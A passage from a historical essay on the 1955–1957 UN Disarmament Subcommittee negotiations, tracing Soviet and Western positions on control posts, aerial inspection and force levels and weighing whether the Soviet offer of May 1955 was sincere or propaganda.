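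Molotov also said he assumed both sides now agreed that the nuclear ban would take effect after three quarters of the conventional cuts. Dulles told him this was incorrect. Dulles was technically right, because the United States had never approved the Anglo-French compromise of 19 April. But the Soviet Union had accepted that compromise in full, and six months later it learned that the United States did not regard the compromise as an agreed position.

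### A resolution for the posts, with Soviet votes against it

In December, the four Western members of the Subcommittee sponsored a General Assembly resolution that called for giving priority to confidence-building measures, including both Eisenhower's plan for blueprints and aerial inspection and Bulganin's plan for control posts at strategic centres. It gave the same priority to any disarmament measures that states could already carry out with adequate safeguards. It also called for further study of Eden's and Faure's ideas and an Indian proposal on nuclear tests.

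Some delegates regretted the change of direction. One said in the United Nations' *First Committee, 807th Meeting* (1955) that the year had produced general acceptance of maximum force levels and much agreement on disarmament by stages, and that other proposals had then superseded this work. The sponsors made a concession on 12 December by accepting Indian wording that kept a comprehensive disarmament plan as the goal, as the United Nations' *First Committee, 810th Meeting* (1955) records.

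The Soviet Union proposed amendments that would have had the Assembly record that the two sides had come closer on force levels, on the phasing of nuclear disarmament and on the need for control. They would also have given the main role to the proposals of 10 May and 21 July, which the Western draft did not mention. The amendments failed, and on 16 December the Assembly adopted resolution 914 (X) by 56 votes to 7. All the votes against came from Warsaw Pact members.

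The Soviet Union had therefore voted against a resolution that gave priority to the control posts it had proposed. Its reason was the one Molotov had given Dulles. The resolution took the posts out of the Soviet plan, paired them with an aerial scheme that Moscow disliked, and left out the cuts and the nuclear ban that were supposed to accompany the posts. The vote was not unanimous, unlike the one in November 1954 that had started this round of talks.

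### The March 1956 plan

On 1 February 1956 Bulganin again declined aerial inspection, according to a chronology held by the Eisenhower Library. A month later, in another *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, Eisenhower (1956) finally replied in full to the objections of the previous September and welcomed their agreement on the importance of safeguards against surprise attack. He also offered to stop making nuclear weapons if Moscow would help set up a satisfactory inspection system. Bulganin told reporters that it was "a very interesting letter and a very good one", according to *Arms Control Plan*, an item in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

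The Subcommittee met in London from 19 March to 4 May, and on 27 March Gromyko introduced a new Soviet plan. It kept the force levels of 10 May 1955 but covered only conventional forces, leaving out the abolition of nuclear weapons. Gromyko said that tying the two kinds of disarmament together had been "a serious obstacle on the way to agreement". He added that his government still stood by the full package of May 1955 and had separated the two only to get a result.

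The control terms were more generous than before, and Clemens and Griffiths point out that most commentators of the period missed this. They changed in four ways:

- A special agreement would list the control posts, and there would be posts at the signatories' foreign bases as well as at home.
- The plan finally defined the objects of control: military units; stores of equipment and ammunition; land, naval and air bases; and factories making conventional arms and ammunition.
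- Inspectors would no longer have to wait for the second stage to enter them.
- The control organ would exist within two months of the treaty's entry into force, and one month before the first reductions.

The last change partly met the oldest Western demand, that inspectors be in position before anyone disarmed. The second and third mattered more for verification. Under the 1956 plan, unlike the 1955 one, inspectors could have entered a barracks during the first cuts and counted the soldiers.

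These terms were easier for Moscow to offer because the plan left out nuclear weapons. Without a ban on producing bombs, inspectors did not need to look for secret bomb factories, which was the hardest problem of control. Inspectors could still enter only what was on the list. But Western governments had always said they feared Soviet conventional forces most, and the plan offered to let foreigners into Soviet army units and arms factories from the beginning.

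The plan also proposed a zone in Central Europe, covering both parts of Germany and the neighbouring states, with limits on foreign troops, no atomic weapons and joint inspection. This resembled Eden's idea from the summit. The plan listed three partial measures that states could take at once, even without agreement on the rest of the plan: an end to hydrogen bomb tests, no atomic weapons for troops in Germany, and a cut of up to 15 per cent in military budgets.

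The West had put forward its own plans, with higher troop limits. The United States now proposed 2.5 million men each for itself, the Soviet Union and China, and 750,000 each for Britain and France. An American paper of 3 April described a first phase with these limits and provisions against surprise attack, which the Soviet Union did not accept.

On 12 July, in the full Disarmament Commission, Gromyko said that the Soviet Union would accept the West's new figures for the great powers "as a first step" if the West promised to go down to the old ones in a second. He also made acceptance conditional on a ceiling of 150,000 to 200,000 for smaller countries, and complained that the West had raised its own figure for them to 500,000. "It is not hard to guess where this new figure came from," he said, referring to the planned West German army. According to a paper NATO circulated that December,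 however, Bulganin had come up with the lower figure at the summit and the West had rejected it as too small. Either way, Gromyko's ceiling would have required the West to give up most of the West German army it had just decided to create.

### The offer of November 1956

In the autumn two crises affected the talks. Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary, and Britain and France, together with Israel, attacked Egypt over control of the Suez Canal. On 17 November Bulganin sent the main governments a long declaration on disarmament.

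NATO's *The Soviet Declaration on Disarmament of 17th November* (1956) calculates that well over half of the declaration had only an indirect bearing on disarmament, and calls it a propaganda diversion from Hungary. The timing supports this view. Although it was presented as a peace proposal, the declaration also claimed that Soviet forces could overrun Western Europe without using nuclear weapons.

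The last third, though, was substantive. It restored the full programme of deep conventional cuts, the abolition of nuclear weapons and the closure of foreign bases, all within two years. It repeated the proposal for control posts, including those at airports, almost in the words of 1955. According to NATO's analysts, the posts were by then generally known as the "Bulganin Plan". The one new idea was that the Soviet Union was ready to consider aerial photography in Europe, to a depth of 800 kilometres on each side of the line between the NATO and Warsaw Pact forces.

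Such a zone would have opened all of West Germany and the Low Countries, a large part of France and some of eastern England to Soviet aerial photography. In the east it would have covered East Germany, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and most of Poland, but only a small piece of the Soviet Union. The proposal was lopsided as an exchange between the two superpowers, and it did not specify when the flights would begin. Still, it was a shift from the Soviet position a year earlier, when Molotov had said that flights could come only at the end of disarmament. NATO's analysts judged that the proposal at least appeared to meet the United States halfway on a point it considered vital, and they expected it to pressure the West to resume negotiations.

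The rest of the control section provided for strict international supervision with all the rights it needed, but did not list those rights and left out the detailed terms of March. Bulganin had also made the condition on the posts explicit in a letter to Eisenhower on 11 September, writing that they had value "only if" they formed an integral part of reductions in arms and forces. That ruled out the Western idea of setting up posts and flights first, to build confidence, and disarming later.

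### Posts by region in April 1957

The American review ended at about the same time. The Subcommittee's last session opened in London on 18 March 1957 and was much more businesslike than the earlier ones. The delegates went through the subject item by item instead of plan by plan, and met informally outside the sessions. The Soviet Union began with its comprehensive programme from November. The West now wanted only partial measures, and on 30 April the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, agreed to discuss those.

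In 1955 Moscow had offered control posts on the territory of all the states concerned. His new proposal limited them to the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries, the eastern United States and the western border regions of the Soviet Union, leaving most of Soviet territory without any. It also delayed the posts at airfields until a second stage, after the great powers had cut their forces to 1.5 million and abolished nuclear weapons. The remaining posts, at ports, railway junctions and highways, would have been useful for spotting an army on the move, but much less useful for spotting a bomber force.

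Clemens and Griffiths also note that the first stage no longer mentioned objects of control or access to them, both of which the Soviet Union had offered the year before. The control organ would operate within the framework of the Security Council and would mainly receive and examine governments' reports on what they had done.

On aerial inspection Moscow moved the other way, accepting the American suggestion of a second zone around the Bering Strait. Papers Past's *Russian Plan*, a news report of 2 May, puts the zone at about 2.78 million square miles of Soviet territory, in eastern Siberia, Kamchatka and Sakhalin, and about 2.73 million of American territory, in Alaska and the western United States. At first sight American observers thought the bargain one-sided, because Boeing, Lockheed and Convair had huge plants in the American part, while Washington knew little about the industrial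 or military importance of eastern Siberia and believed that northern Kamchatka was largely wasteland.

Stassen gave Zorin the American answer in an *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation*. He calculated that the zone would open 77 per cent of the United States but only 32 per cent of the Soviet Union. Both sides' arithmetic was correct. The two areas were almost equal, but the percentages differed because the Soviet Union was about two and a half times as big as the United States. Stassen wanted both the areas and the percentages to be roughly equal, which would presumably have meant counting a good deal of Canada on the Western side. He asked for the European zone to move north and east, and for more extensive ground posts equipped with radar. Soviet diplomats had already indicated that the boundaries were negotiable.

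By the early summer of 1957, both governments had accepted ground posts and inspection flights in principle, for limited areas and as part of a first agreement that also reduced forces. This was a considerable change since the Geneva summit, and the remaining dispute about inspection was largely over which areas to inspect.

Stassen's memorandum also suggested a sensible way to limit monitoring. The Soviet Union had proposed to cut armaments by 15 per cent. Stassen replied that nobody could check a percentage cut without knowing the total, which Moscow did not want to reveal. He suggested that each side instead list a definite number of particular weapons and deliver them to depots under international supervision. The inspectors would only have to count what arrived, and neither side would have to show what it had kept.

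The force levels were a bigger problem. Stassen wrote that the first cut should be moderate, to 2.5 million men, because the Soviet Union would accept only partial inspection at first. If that went well, the United States might go to 2.1 million, and later perhaps to 1.7 million, but not lower. The United States also refused to promise never to use nuclear weapons. It would agree to use them only against a nuclear attack or an attack too large to repel in any other way, and each state would decide for itself when that was the case.

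### The end of the talks

The session went on through the summer, and the Soviet side became impatient. The Western delegates said they could not settle an inspection zone in Europe without consulting the countries inside it, which meant taking every draft to NATO. Stassen had warned in his *Letter From the President's Special Assistant (Stassen) to the Secretary of State* that Moscow resented being the last to learn of American positions that were widely known elsewhere.

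On 27 August Zorin, who was chairing the meeting, read out a Soviet government statement that took about ninety minutes. The text is in the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Fifty-First Meeting* (1957). In it, the Soviet government accused the West of playing a "double game" by using the talks as cover for arming NATO with atomic weapons, and said that the Subcommittee had not advanced "one inch".

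Along with abuse, the statement made fairly precise complaints. The West had once proposed force levels of 1 to 1.5 million and was now offering 2.5, 2.1 and 1.7 million. Any cut below 2.5 million would depend on settling political disputes, and on 29 July the three Western powers and West Germany had declared that German reunification had to come before a disarmament agreement. The United States would at first accept only a twelve-month pause in nuclear tests, which the Soviet government said was no longer than it took to prepare the next series. Even that pause depended on an agreement to stop producing nuclear material for weapons.

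The control posts were still on offer. The Soviet government referred to its proposal of 30 April for posts at large ports, railway junctions and main highways, and did not mention airfields. It would also accept posts in the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and the Pacific to supervise a two- or three-year suspension of nuclear tests. This was a real concession, because in 1956 Moscow had held that a test ban needed no inspection.

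It rejected the latest Western plan for inspection flights, which would have covered all of the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, as a way of collecting targets for an attack. But it repeated the reasoning of the 10 May 1955 proposal, adding that if states cut their forces, banned nuclear weapons and closed their foreign bases, the obstacles even to such flights would "spontaneously" disappear.

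The Western powers presented a new package informally on the same day and formally on 29 August. States had to accept the package as a whole, so a halt to tests could not go ahead by itself. In September the British delegate, Allan Noble, proposed an adjournment. Zorin supported him and said that nobody could set a date for the next meeting until after the General Assembly's debate. Moch was more hopeful and told the Subcommittee that the gulf between the two sides seemed "on the whole less wide" than at the start of the session (the United Nations record of the debate has both speeches). The last meeting was on 6 September. Four days later Dulles told the press that the talks had made more progress than any earlier ones. The Soviet Union refused to take part in the Subcommittee again.

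Clemens and Griffiths draw on Bechhoefer for four plausible explanations of the walkout. Having to clear everything with NATO had slowed the Subcommittee. Stassen had lost standing in Washington, so there was little point in bargaining with him. The Western package ruled out a quick agreement on nuclear tests. A breakdown might also influence the coming West German election. The Soviet Union had just tested an intercontinental missile, and it launched the first satellite in October. Bechhoefer doubts that these advances explain the walkout, because Moscow returned to serious talks on nuclear tests and surprise attack the next year.

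Control posts came up again in late 1958, when experts from both sides met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks. Khrushchev revived the idea in July 1963, while negotiators in Moscow were finishing the treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

### Which side retreated

Each side accused the other of retreating from its earlier positions, and both could point to examples. The table shows what happened to the main terms after 10 May 1955.

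| Term | Soviet Union | Western powers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed control posts | Kept throughout; extended to foreign bases in March 1956; limited to certain regions, with airfields postponed, in April 1957 | United States willing from October 1955 if Moscow also accepted flights; asked for more posts, with radar, in 1957 |
| Access to objects of control | Brought forward to the start in March 1956; missing from the first stage in April 1957 | Dropped the demand for comprehensive inspection at the outset, in return for smaller cuts, in 1957 |
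| Aerial inspection | Refused at first; accepted for a final stage in November 1955, and for limited zones from November 1956 | Made it a condition of agreement from July 1955 |
| Force levels for the great powers | Kept 1 to 1.5 million; accepted 2.5 million as a first step in July 1956 | American reservation in September 1955; 2.5 million from March 1956; American floor of 1.7 million in 1957 |
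| Force levels for other states | New ceiling of 150,000 to 200,000 from July 1955 | Rejected the ceiling |
| Abolition of nuclear weapons | Left out in March 1956; restored that November; reduced to a promise not to use them in the partial plan of April 1957 | Kept as a distant goal; United States denied in November 1955 that it had agreed to start after three quarters of the cuts |
| Political settlements | No longer a condition by 1956 | German reunification a condition by July 1957 |
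| Foreign bases | Left out in July 1955 and March 1956; restored in November 1956; only some bases in April 1957 | Refused to close them |

The best-known charge against Moscow dates from the spring of 1956, when a Western delegate told Gromyko that the Soviet delegation had "alas" retreated on two points since 10 May 1955. It no longer made political settlements a condition of disarmament, and it had cut the link between nuclear and conventional disarmament. The speaker in the United Nations record was evidently Nutting, because he names all the other Western delegates.

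It is strange to call the first of these a retreat. If the Soviet Union had really meant that disarmament must wait for a settlement in Germany, dropping that condition removed an obstacle. The second point was fair. The West had insisted for years that any comprehensive plan must cover nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had accepted a Western timetable for them, then removed them from its plan ten months later. Nutting worried in particular about the "fourth country" problem, the danger that more states would acquire the bomb while the great powers negotiated over conventional forces. But he had less reason to complain than he suggested. As Gromyko reminded him, Macmillan had argued in November 1955 that nobody could safely abolish nuclear weapons yet, and had suggested beginning with conventional forces. By November 1956 the Soviet programme again linked nuclear and conventional disarmament.

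Nutting also regretted that Moscow had not met the Western position on control. But Moscow had come closer to it than ever before, and the finding of Clemens and Griffiths counts against his criticism here. The March 1956 plan he was criticizing was an advance in what foreigners would be allowed to see. It gave inspectors earlier access to a longer list of places, under a control organ that would exist before the first cuts.

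His defence of the West was weaker still. He said the Western powers had never rejected force levels of 1.5 million, but only wanted 2.5 million in the first stage and would negotiate the final figure later. This may have accurately described the British position. But the American reservation had been in force for more than half a year, and when Washington did name a final figure, in 1957, it went no lower than 1.7 million. The Soviet complaint about force levels, though premature in 1956, was therefore correct by 1957.

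The Soviet Union retreated on control in April 1957. It dropped early access to the objects of control, kept the posts out of most of its own territory and postponed those at airfields. It could argue that the smaller agreement now under discussion needed less inspection, and Stassen used the same logic when he offered smaller cuts. This argument explains the loss of early access better than the delay at airfields, because the posts were meant to warn of a surprise attack, and the danger of one did not depend on the size of the agreed troop cuts.

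The order of events counts against Washington. The United States withdrew its support for the force levels in September 1955, after the Soviet Union had accepted them. By then the Soviet Union had added the ceiling aimed at West Germany, but it had not taken back anything important from its May proposal. It retreated on inspection nineteen months later. In between, it made its best offer on control to a Subcommittee in which the American delegate was not free to settle the final size of the armies to be inspected.

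## The case that the offer was a sincere opening

Philip Noel-Baker, a Labour MP who had worked on disarmament since the early years of the League of Nations, believed that the Soviet Union meant its offer and that the West wasted the chance. He developed this argument in *The Arms Race* (1958), having made its main points in the House of Commons on 23 July 1957, while the Subcommittee was still meeting. In that speech, recorded in Hansard, he said the Soviet Union had for ten years been "guilty of obstruction and sabotage", calling for a ban on the atomic bomb while rushing to build its own. He thought it had been "overwhelmingly to blame" until May 1955.

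On 10 May, the Russians suddenly accepted seven points that the Western delegates had been pressing on them for weeks. Noel-Baker named only six: the force ceilings, matching cuts in conventional arms, the Western formula on the use of nuclear weapons, the three-quarters rule for nuclear disarmament, the single control organ, and that organ's powers, on which he said the Russians "went very far".

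"For the first time it looked like business," he told the House, and he thought the Subcommittee should have started writing a treaty. "At the very moment the Russians became serious we ran away," he said. The Subcommittee instead adjourned, and when it met again the Western proposals were gone.

He was too generous on two of the six points. The Soviet formula on nuclear use, unlike the Western one, left the decision to the Security Council, and inspectors would have had no right to look beyond the listed sites. The text supports the other four points well.

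Noel-Baker also thought governments could test sincerity by starting to draft an agreement. He believed the real difficulties of disarmament appeared only when governments wrote an agreement out in clauses, and he complained that the Anglo-French memorandum, which ministers were still calling the best plan yet, was only 61 lines long. In his Nobel lecture, *Peace and the Arms Race*, Noel-Baker (1959) applied the same test to Khrushchev's later plan for general disarmament. He said that perhaps nobody knew whether Khrushchev was sincere, but that serious negotiation would show it "within a week". The Subcommittee's records suggest that a week was optimistic. But the Western governments never tried the test in 1955, and Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that, as a result, nobody fully assessed Soviet policy.

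Alva Myrdal, who headed Swedish disarmament policy from 1962 to 1973, also counted 1955 among the best chances for disarmament in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976). She accused both superpowers of playing a game in which each proposed disarmament on conditions it knew the other would refuse. The May offer was unusual by that standard because so many of its conditions were the West's own. But it also called for closing all foreign bases, which the United States was bound to refuse, and when Bulganin dropped that condition in July, he added the ceiling aimed at West Germany.

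The historian Vojtech Mastny, in *The Cambridge History of the Cold War* (2010), credits Khrushchev with a genuine interest in disarmament. He attributes this interest to Khrushchev's belief that the Soviet Union could safely rely less on military power and would gain from a less militarized cold war.

### Why Moscow might have wanted an agreement

According to Swann's *British Attitudes towards the Soviet Union, 1951-1956* (1994), British officials at the time saw the hydrogen bomb as the main reason for a change in Soviet policy, because it had made a general war pointless for either side. They also pointed to the cost of Soviet arms and of supporting China and the Eastern European governments, and to a Western alliance now too solid to break up. A Council of Europe paper that cites the Geneva summit lists what appear to be Soviet aims, including a lighter arms burden, more foreign trade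 and a West German army of no more than 200,000 men.

The control posts also addressed a more specific Soviet fear. In 1955 the United States was far better able than the Soviet Union to deliver nuclear weapons over long distances. Bloomfield and colleagues count a few hundred American B-36 heavy bombers and a growing fleet of B-47s, which could reach Soviet targets from forward bases and by refuelling in the air. The Soviet air force still depended mainly on about 700 ageing copies of a wartime American bomber.

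Surprise attack was also an issue in Soviet politics. Bulganin and Khrushchev had accused Malenkov of leaving the country open to one, and on 8 May 1955, two days before Malik presented the plan, the Soviet press carried several statements by defence officials about striking first if an enemy was preparing to attack. A government with these worries had good reason to want observers at Western airfields, and even more reason to want them at American bases abroad. Moscow extended its proposal to those bases in March 1956.

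### Which concessions cost something

A concession is good evidence of intent only if an insincere government would have had a reason not to make it. The most famous concession, on force levels, is therefore rather weak evidence, because a government that accepts a ceiling on paper gives up nothing until a treaty is signed.

The admission about hidden weapons is much better evidence, because it immediately hurt the Soviet-backed peace movement. In January 1955 the World Peace Council, the movement's main international body, had launched the Vienna Appeal, a mass petition against preparations for nuclear war. The movement had traditionally demanded an outright ban on the bomb. Four months later the Soviet government announced that a state could evade such a ban and that inspectors might not catch it. Clemens and Griffiths call this "entirely counterproductive" for the ban-the-bomb campaign.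 The council postponed a meeting from May to June, apparently to work out a position consistent with the new proposals, and peace campaigners had trouble turning a staged plan with percentages into slogans.

Moscow did not need the admission to justify keeping inspectors out of Soviet factories. A sceptic can argue that it served this purpose, since there was less reason to let inspectors in if they could not find hidden bombs. But the Soviet Union could already argue that inspection was a cover for espionage. That argument did not harm its own petition, whereas the admission weakened its best slogan.

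The Soviet protest against the adjournment on 18 May also suggests that the offer was sincere, but it is weaker evidence. A government that had made the offer for show would have welcomed a break that spared it questions about the details. But the four Western delegations had the majority, so Moscow could protest with little risk that the talks would continue.

Soviet conduct over the next two years is stronger evidence. According to the US State Department document, Moscow was still keeping to equal force levels in 1957. It had also improved its control terms in March 1956, long after the offer had made its impression. Hardly anyone noticed the improvement, so it would have served little purpose if the terms were meant only to impress the public.

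### Austria, Porkkala and the army

In January 1956 Eisenhower declined Bulganin's proposed treaty of friendship and asked for deeds instead of words. On 1 February, Clemens and Griffiths report, Bulganin replied that the Soviet Union had reduced its army and military budget, closed foreign bases such as Porkkala, and taken the initiative in concluding the Austrian State Treaty.

The Austrian treaty is the most impressive evidence of Soviet sincerity. The occupying powers signed it within a week of the May offer, and Soviet troops then left the part of the country they had held since 1945. Moscow also gave up two naval bases, Porkkala on the Finnish coast near Helsinki and Port Arthur in China. It then claimed to have no foreign bases left, but it still had many in Eastern Europe.

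Bloomfield and colleagues put the reduction in Soviet ground forces at about 2 million men in 1955 and 1956. No foreign inspectors observed the reduction, so outsiders had to rely on Soviet announcements and their own intelligence. The United States and its allies had already made large cuts after the Korean armistice of 1953, so the Soviet Union was partly catching up.

Moscow had its own reasons for all of this. Bloomfield and colleagues see the Austrian treaty as part of an effort to encourage neutralism in Western Europe. Savings from troop cuts helped pay for missiles, and employment in Soviet research and development institutions rose by 23 per cent between July 1955 and December 1956. The proposed ceiling of 1.5 million men would probably have forced the United States to close many of its overseas bases, while the Soviet Union could have kept its discharged soldiers in reserve training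 close to any likely battlefield.

The self-interested motives often cited against Soviet sincerity make the offer of force ceilings easier to believe. A government that intends to shrink its army anyway loses little by signing a treaty that obliges its rivals to shrink theirs, so Moscow was probably sincere about troop numbers. That does not settle whether the ceilings would have been a good bargain for the West. Nor do these cuts and withdrawals show that the Soviet Union was ready for inspection, since it made them without admitting a single inspector.

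### What Soviet media did with the American reservation

Clemens and Griffiths looked for evidence of Soviet intentions outside the negotiations. They compared Soviet diplomats' proposals with the public messages of Soviet newspapers, journals and Moscow-supported peace organizations from the same months.

The Soviet press at first kept to a hard line despite Vyshinsky's conciliatory speech of September 1954, mostly attacking West German rearmament. One typical comment read, "He who wants disarmament cannot rearm West German militarism." The press softened its tone from the middle of March 1955, at about the time that Soviet diplomacy became milder on disarmament and towards Yugoslavia and Austria. After 10 May the peace organizations emphasized that East and West were now so close that agreement was "only a matter of good will".

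On 6 September, Stassen announced the reservation. Clemens and Griffiths write that Soviet propagandists might have been expected to exploit this reluctance to stand by earlier positions mercilessly, more than any other Western move. Soviet diplomats did attack it in the closed sessions of the Subcommittee and later at the foreign ministers' conference.

The Soviet Union made very little public use of the reservation. The official journal of the Cominform, the organization that linked the Soviet and European Communist parties, hardly mentioned it. The journal first did so on 25 November, more than eleven weeks after the reservation, and again on 30 December. Even the May proposals seem to have had less publicity than one would expect. A Soviet magazine reported that many speakers at a World Peace Council assembly in Helsinki in June regretted that people in the West still did not know enough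 about the proposals.

This restraint counts against the view that the offer was meant to embarrass the West. A government with that aim would have waited for the West to back away from its own terms and then publicized the retreat repeatedly. Moscow did not publicize it, which suggests that it still wanted something from Washington and did not want to hurt its chances of getting it.

Clemens and Griffiths allow that Moscow may have wanted better relations rather than disarmament. They suggest that it kept quiet because a campaign of exposure would have discouraged any American leaders inclined to be less hostile. In 1955 Soviet writers were dividing the American leadership into "madmen", including Dulles and Vice President Richard Nixon, and "sober" figures such as Adlai Stevenson, the Democrat who had run against Eisenhower in 1952. These writers put Eisenhower in neither camp and described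 Open Skies as sincere, though open to abuse by the people around him. Clemens and Griffiths trace the method to Lenin, who explained the reasoning for this kind of "divide and conquer" in his instructions to the Soviet delegation at the Genoa conference of 1922.

The Soviet media's treatment of West Germany supports this second explanation. They campaigned hard against rearmament until the Western governments completed ratification in May 1955, then largely dropped the subject, although Moscow had no pending bargain there that silence could protect. If the Soviet media were holding back criticism of the West in general, we can infer little about disarmament in particular from their silence about the reservation. That silence is strong evidence that Moscow wanted more than to expose the West, but it does little to rule out the possibility that Moscow wanted a détente and used disarmament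 to get one.

Another limit of the finding is that, for 1955, Clemens and Griffiths quote and date individual articles rather than counting coverage. "Little public use" is therefore the judgement of two careful readers, and a count would be useful.

### Détente without inspection

The strongest objection is that the Soviet leaders' sincere wish to avoid war need not have meant that they wanted disarmament. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the same fear of nuclear war could have led Moscow to want only calmer relations, which a friendly line on disarmament would help whether or not Moscow intended to accept serious inspection. They do not think the evidence can show which of these Moscow wanted. Khrushchev told the party's Central Committee in July 1955 that the May proposals allowed Moscow to take the initiative.

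British ministers held a version of this view. On 30 November 1955 Macmillan told the Commons that the May proposals contained several ideas the West had long urged, but that the West had put them forward on condition that a treaty included effective control, which Moscow had not yet accepted (Hansard, 1955). According to Swann, Macmillan had said after the Geneva summit that "there ain't gonna be no war", but by the end of the year the Foreign Office had concluded that Moscow still aimed at global supremacy and had only changed its means.

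The objection is correct about the general right of search, but less convincing about the posts. If Moscow had wanted only a better atmosphere, it could have achieved that with the Austrian treaty, the summit and some vague language about control. Fear of war was also a direct reason to want the posts, so the wish for détente is harder to separate from the wish for this kind of inspection than the objection implies.

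The Soviet Union was bluffing about its bombers, which is more awkward for the view that the offer was sincere. On and around May Day 1955, and again at an air show in July, it flew its new long-range aircraft over Moscow, probably putting up every one it had. Many Western observers concluded that the United States was about to lose its lead in the air. Bloomfield and colleagues infer that Moscow did not expect Western inspectors to uncover its weaknesses any time soon. Observers living at Soviet airfields might well have uncovered them, depending on which airfields they were allowed to watch. It is hard to believe that a government fully expecting such observers within a year would have staged the bluff.

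The Soviet leaders may have disagreed about the offer, so some may have been sincere and others not. Bloomfield and colleagues raise the possibility that some leaders persuaded the rest that the Soviet Union would lose nothing and gain a good deal if the West accepted. Clemens and Griffiths believe that Khrushchev gained effective control of foreign policy between March and July 1955, which means the offer was made during the handover.

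### How far the case reaches

The argument for sincerity is strongest for the force ceilings and the control posts, though it is less certain for posts at airfields. Western critics said the posts were not serious because they would not have covered missile sites. Bloomfield and colleagues answer that some Soviet strategists did not expect a missile attack without a visible build-up of conventional forces, so Moscow could still have believed in the posts. They are less sure that the test ban offer was sincere. Moscow probably expected Washington to refuse a ban, and Soviet weapons designers were catching up fast, so Moscow could put off deciding whether it wanted one.

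The case for sincerity does not extend to the proposal's call to abolish nuclear weapons by the end of 1957. In 1955 the Soviet Union apparently put its most promising missile programmes on a crash basis, and abolition would have removed the weapons in which it hoped to overtake the United States. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that, on military grounds, Moscow did not see comprehensive disarmament as a vital interest in these years.

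The 1955 plan also had no answer to its own warning about hidden stocks. In 1959 Noel-Baker accepted that a dishonest government might hide 10 or 20 per cent of its bombs, and proposed to make the hidden bombs useless by abolishing the aircraft and missiles that could carry them, which inspectors could check much more easily. But the Soviet plan only reduced conventional forces and did not abolish bombers, so a government that hid bombs could also have kept the aircraft to drop them.

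## The case that the offer was a propaganda move

On the propaganda reading, Moscow wrote the 10 May proposal for newspaper readers in Western Europe, who would like it and turn against their own governments' arms programmes, and never expected to have to carry it out. A government can make a generous-sounding offer in order to have it refused, because the public may then blame whoever turned it down.

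Molotov had recommended an offer of this kind a year earlier. In a note to Malenkov and Khrushchev on 26 March 1954, he suggested telling the West that the Soviet Union might join NATO. He thought the Western governments would most likely object and so expose themselves as the organizers of a military bloc. He thought their agreement would also be a great success, because Soviet membership would change the character of the alliance. Moscow made the NATO offer within days, and the West rejected it in May. Molotov was still foreign minister in 1955, and his ministry sent Malik instructions.

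### The timing

Malik presented the plan on 10 May, just after West Germany joined NATO and on the same day that the Western powers issued their invitation to a summit. The next day Bulganin and Molotov were in Warsaw to found the Soviet bloc's alliance, and History Today's *The Warsaw Pact* notes that they took two marshals with them. A peace plan was obviously useful to a government that was about to put Eastern Europe's armies under a Soviet commander. Clemens and Griffiths suggest that Moscow may also have wanted to set the mood for the summit.

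Bulganin openly opposed West German rearmament. *When the Big Four Meet*, an analysis in the American magazine The New Republic from the weeks before the summit, quotes him calling in Warsaw for "an extensive and comprehensive struggle against the implementation of the Paris agreements", the treaties that let West Germany rearm. The treaties had just come into force, but West Germany did not have an army yet, so there was still much to prevent.

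Mastny, in *We Are in a Bind*, connects the new Warsaw Pact with the same purpose. He argues that Khrushchev wanted a European security system dominated by the Soviet Union, and thought he could manoeuvre the Western powers into accepting it against their will. He quotes a NATO assessment of the pact as "a cardboard castle", which Moscow could offer to dismantle piece by piece if NATO did the same. If that is right, Moscow may have valued both the pact and the disarmament plan partly as propaganda.

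Mastny also reports that the Warsaw meeting was originally due on 25 April. Had it been held then, Moscow would have founded a military alliance two weeks before offering to disarm. Making the offer first looked better, although there is no evidence that anyone arranged the order for that reason.

The main weakness of the timing argument is that the biggest concession predates all these events. Bulganin (1955), in *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, N. A. Bulganin Address*, dated it to March, when the Presidium, the small group that ran the party and the country, decided to accept the Western idea of fixed force levels. The West had not yet issued its summit invitation. The Paris agreements were not yet in force, so the leaders may have hoped to influence their ratification, but if so, they missed the best time to do it. The events of May may explain when Moscow published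 its offer, but they do much less to explain why the policy changed. A government that wanted an agreement would also have wanted to present its best terms before a summit.

### Terms the West was bound to refuse

The Harvard Crimson's *Disarmament Prospects* says Stassen described a routine that diplomats on both sides had learned. One side would submit a very complicated proposal, knowing that the other would eventually find it unacceptable, and would gain time for its own weapons programmes while the talks dragged on.

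The 10 May proposal fits this description quite well. The United States was not going to close all its overseas bases in two years or accept a Soviet veto over action against violators. The great powers also could not realistically have begun disarming in less than eight months. Some of the political demands did not belong in the Subcommittee at all. On 12 May The Press (1955) quoted a spokesman as saying that the withdrawal of troops from Germany fell outside its scope. Moscow presumably knew this, which suggests that it wrote those demands mainly for people outside the Subcommittee.

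Western leaders had similar doubts in private. NATO's *Summary Reports of the North Atlantic Council* (1955) record what Dulles told the NATO foreign ministers in mid-July, a few days before the summit. The United States, Britain and France thought the May proposals were an advance, but their sincerity "must be questionable" because the political conditions might let Moscow put off the useful parts indefinitely. The Council's chairman saw a "coherent and deeply studied policy" of isolating each question and dividing the West. He considered the Austrian treaty part of this policy because he thought it had required no substantial sacrifice from the Soviet Union.

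These remarks deserve some weight because the ministers were not speaking to the public. But Dulles was inferring motives from the text, as everyone outside Moscow had to, and his main reason for doubt soon disappeared. Bulganin's revised plan at the summit left out the political declaration, along with the timetable and the closure of bases. If Moscow had included those terms to guarantee a refusal, it is odd that it dropped them at the summit. A sceptic can fairly reply that the new ceiling aimed at the West German army was just as likely to produce a refusal.

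The New Republic had guessed that the bases were negotiable. It saw a problem with closing them, because if the plan broke down, the United States would take much longer to reopen a base in Pakistan than the Soviet Union would to call up a division again. It suggested keeping the bases on standby, as the US Navy did with its mothballed ships. The Subcommittee adjourned before anyone could put such a compromise to Malik.

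Moscow's later use of another demand, that all troops withdraw "behind their national frontiers", is better evidence of propaganda. According to the CIA, Soviet leaders stopped making the demand explicitly between the autumn of 1956 and the spring of 1958, then repeated it in four major statements in less than nine months. The gap began around the time Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising, when calling for every army to go home would have been embarrassing. Moscow apparently made the demand when it was convenient. But Moscow was able to drop it for a year and a half, so it was hardly the fixed condition that Dulles feared.

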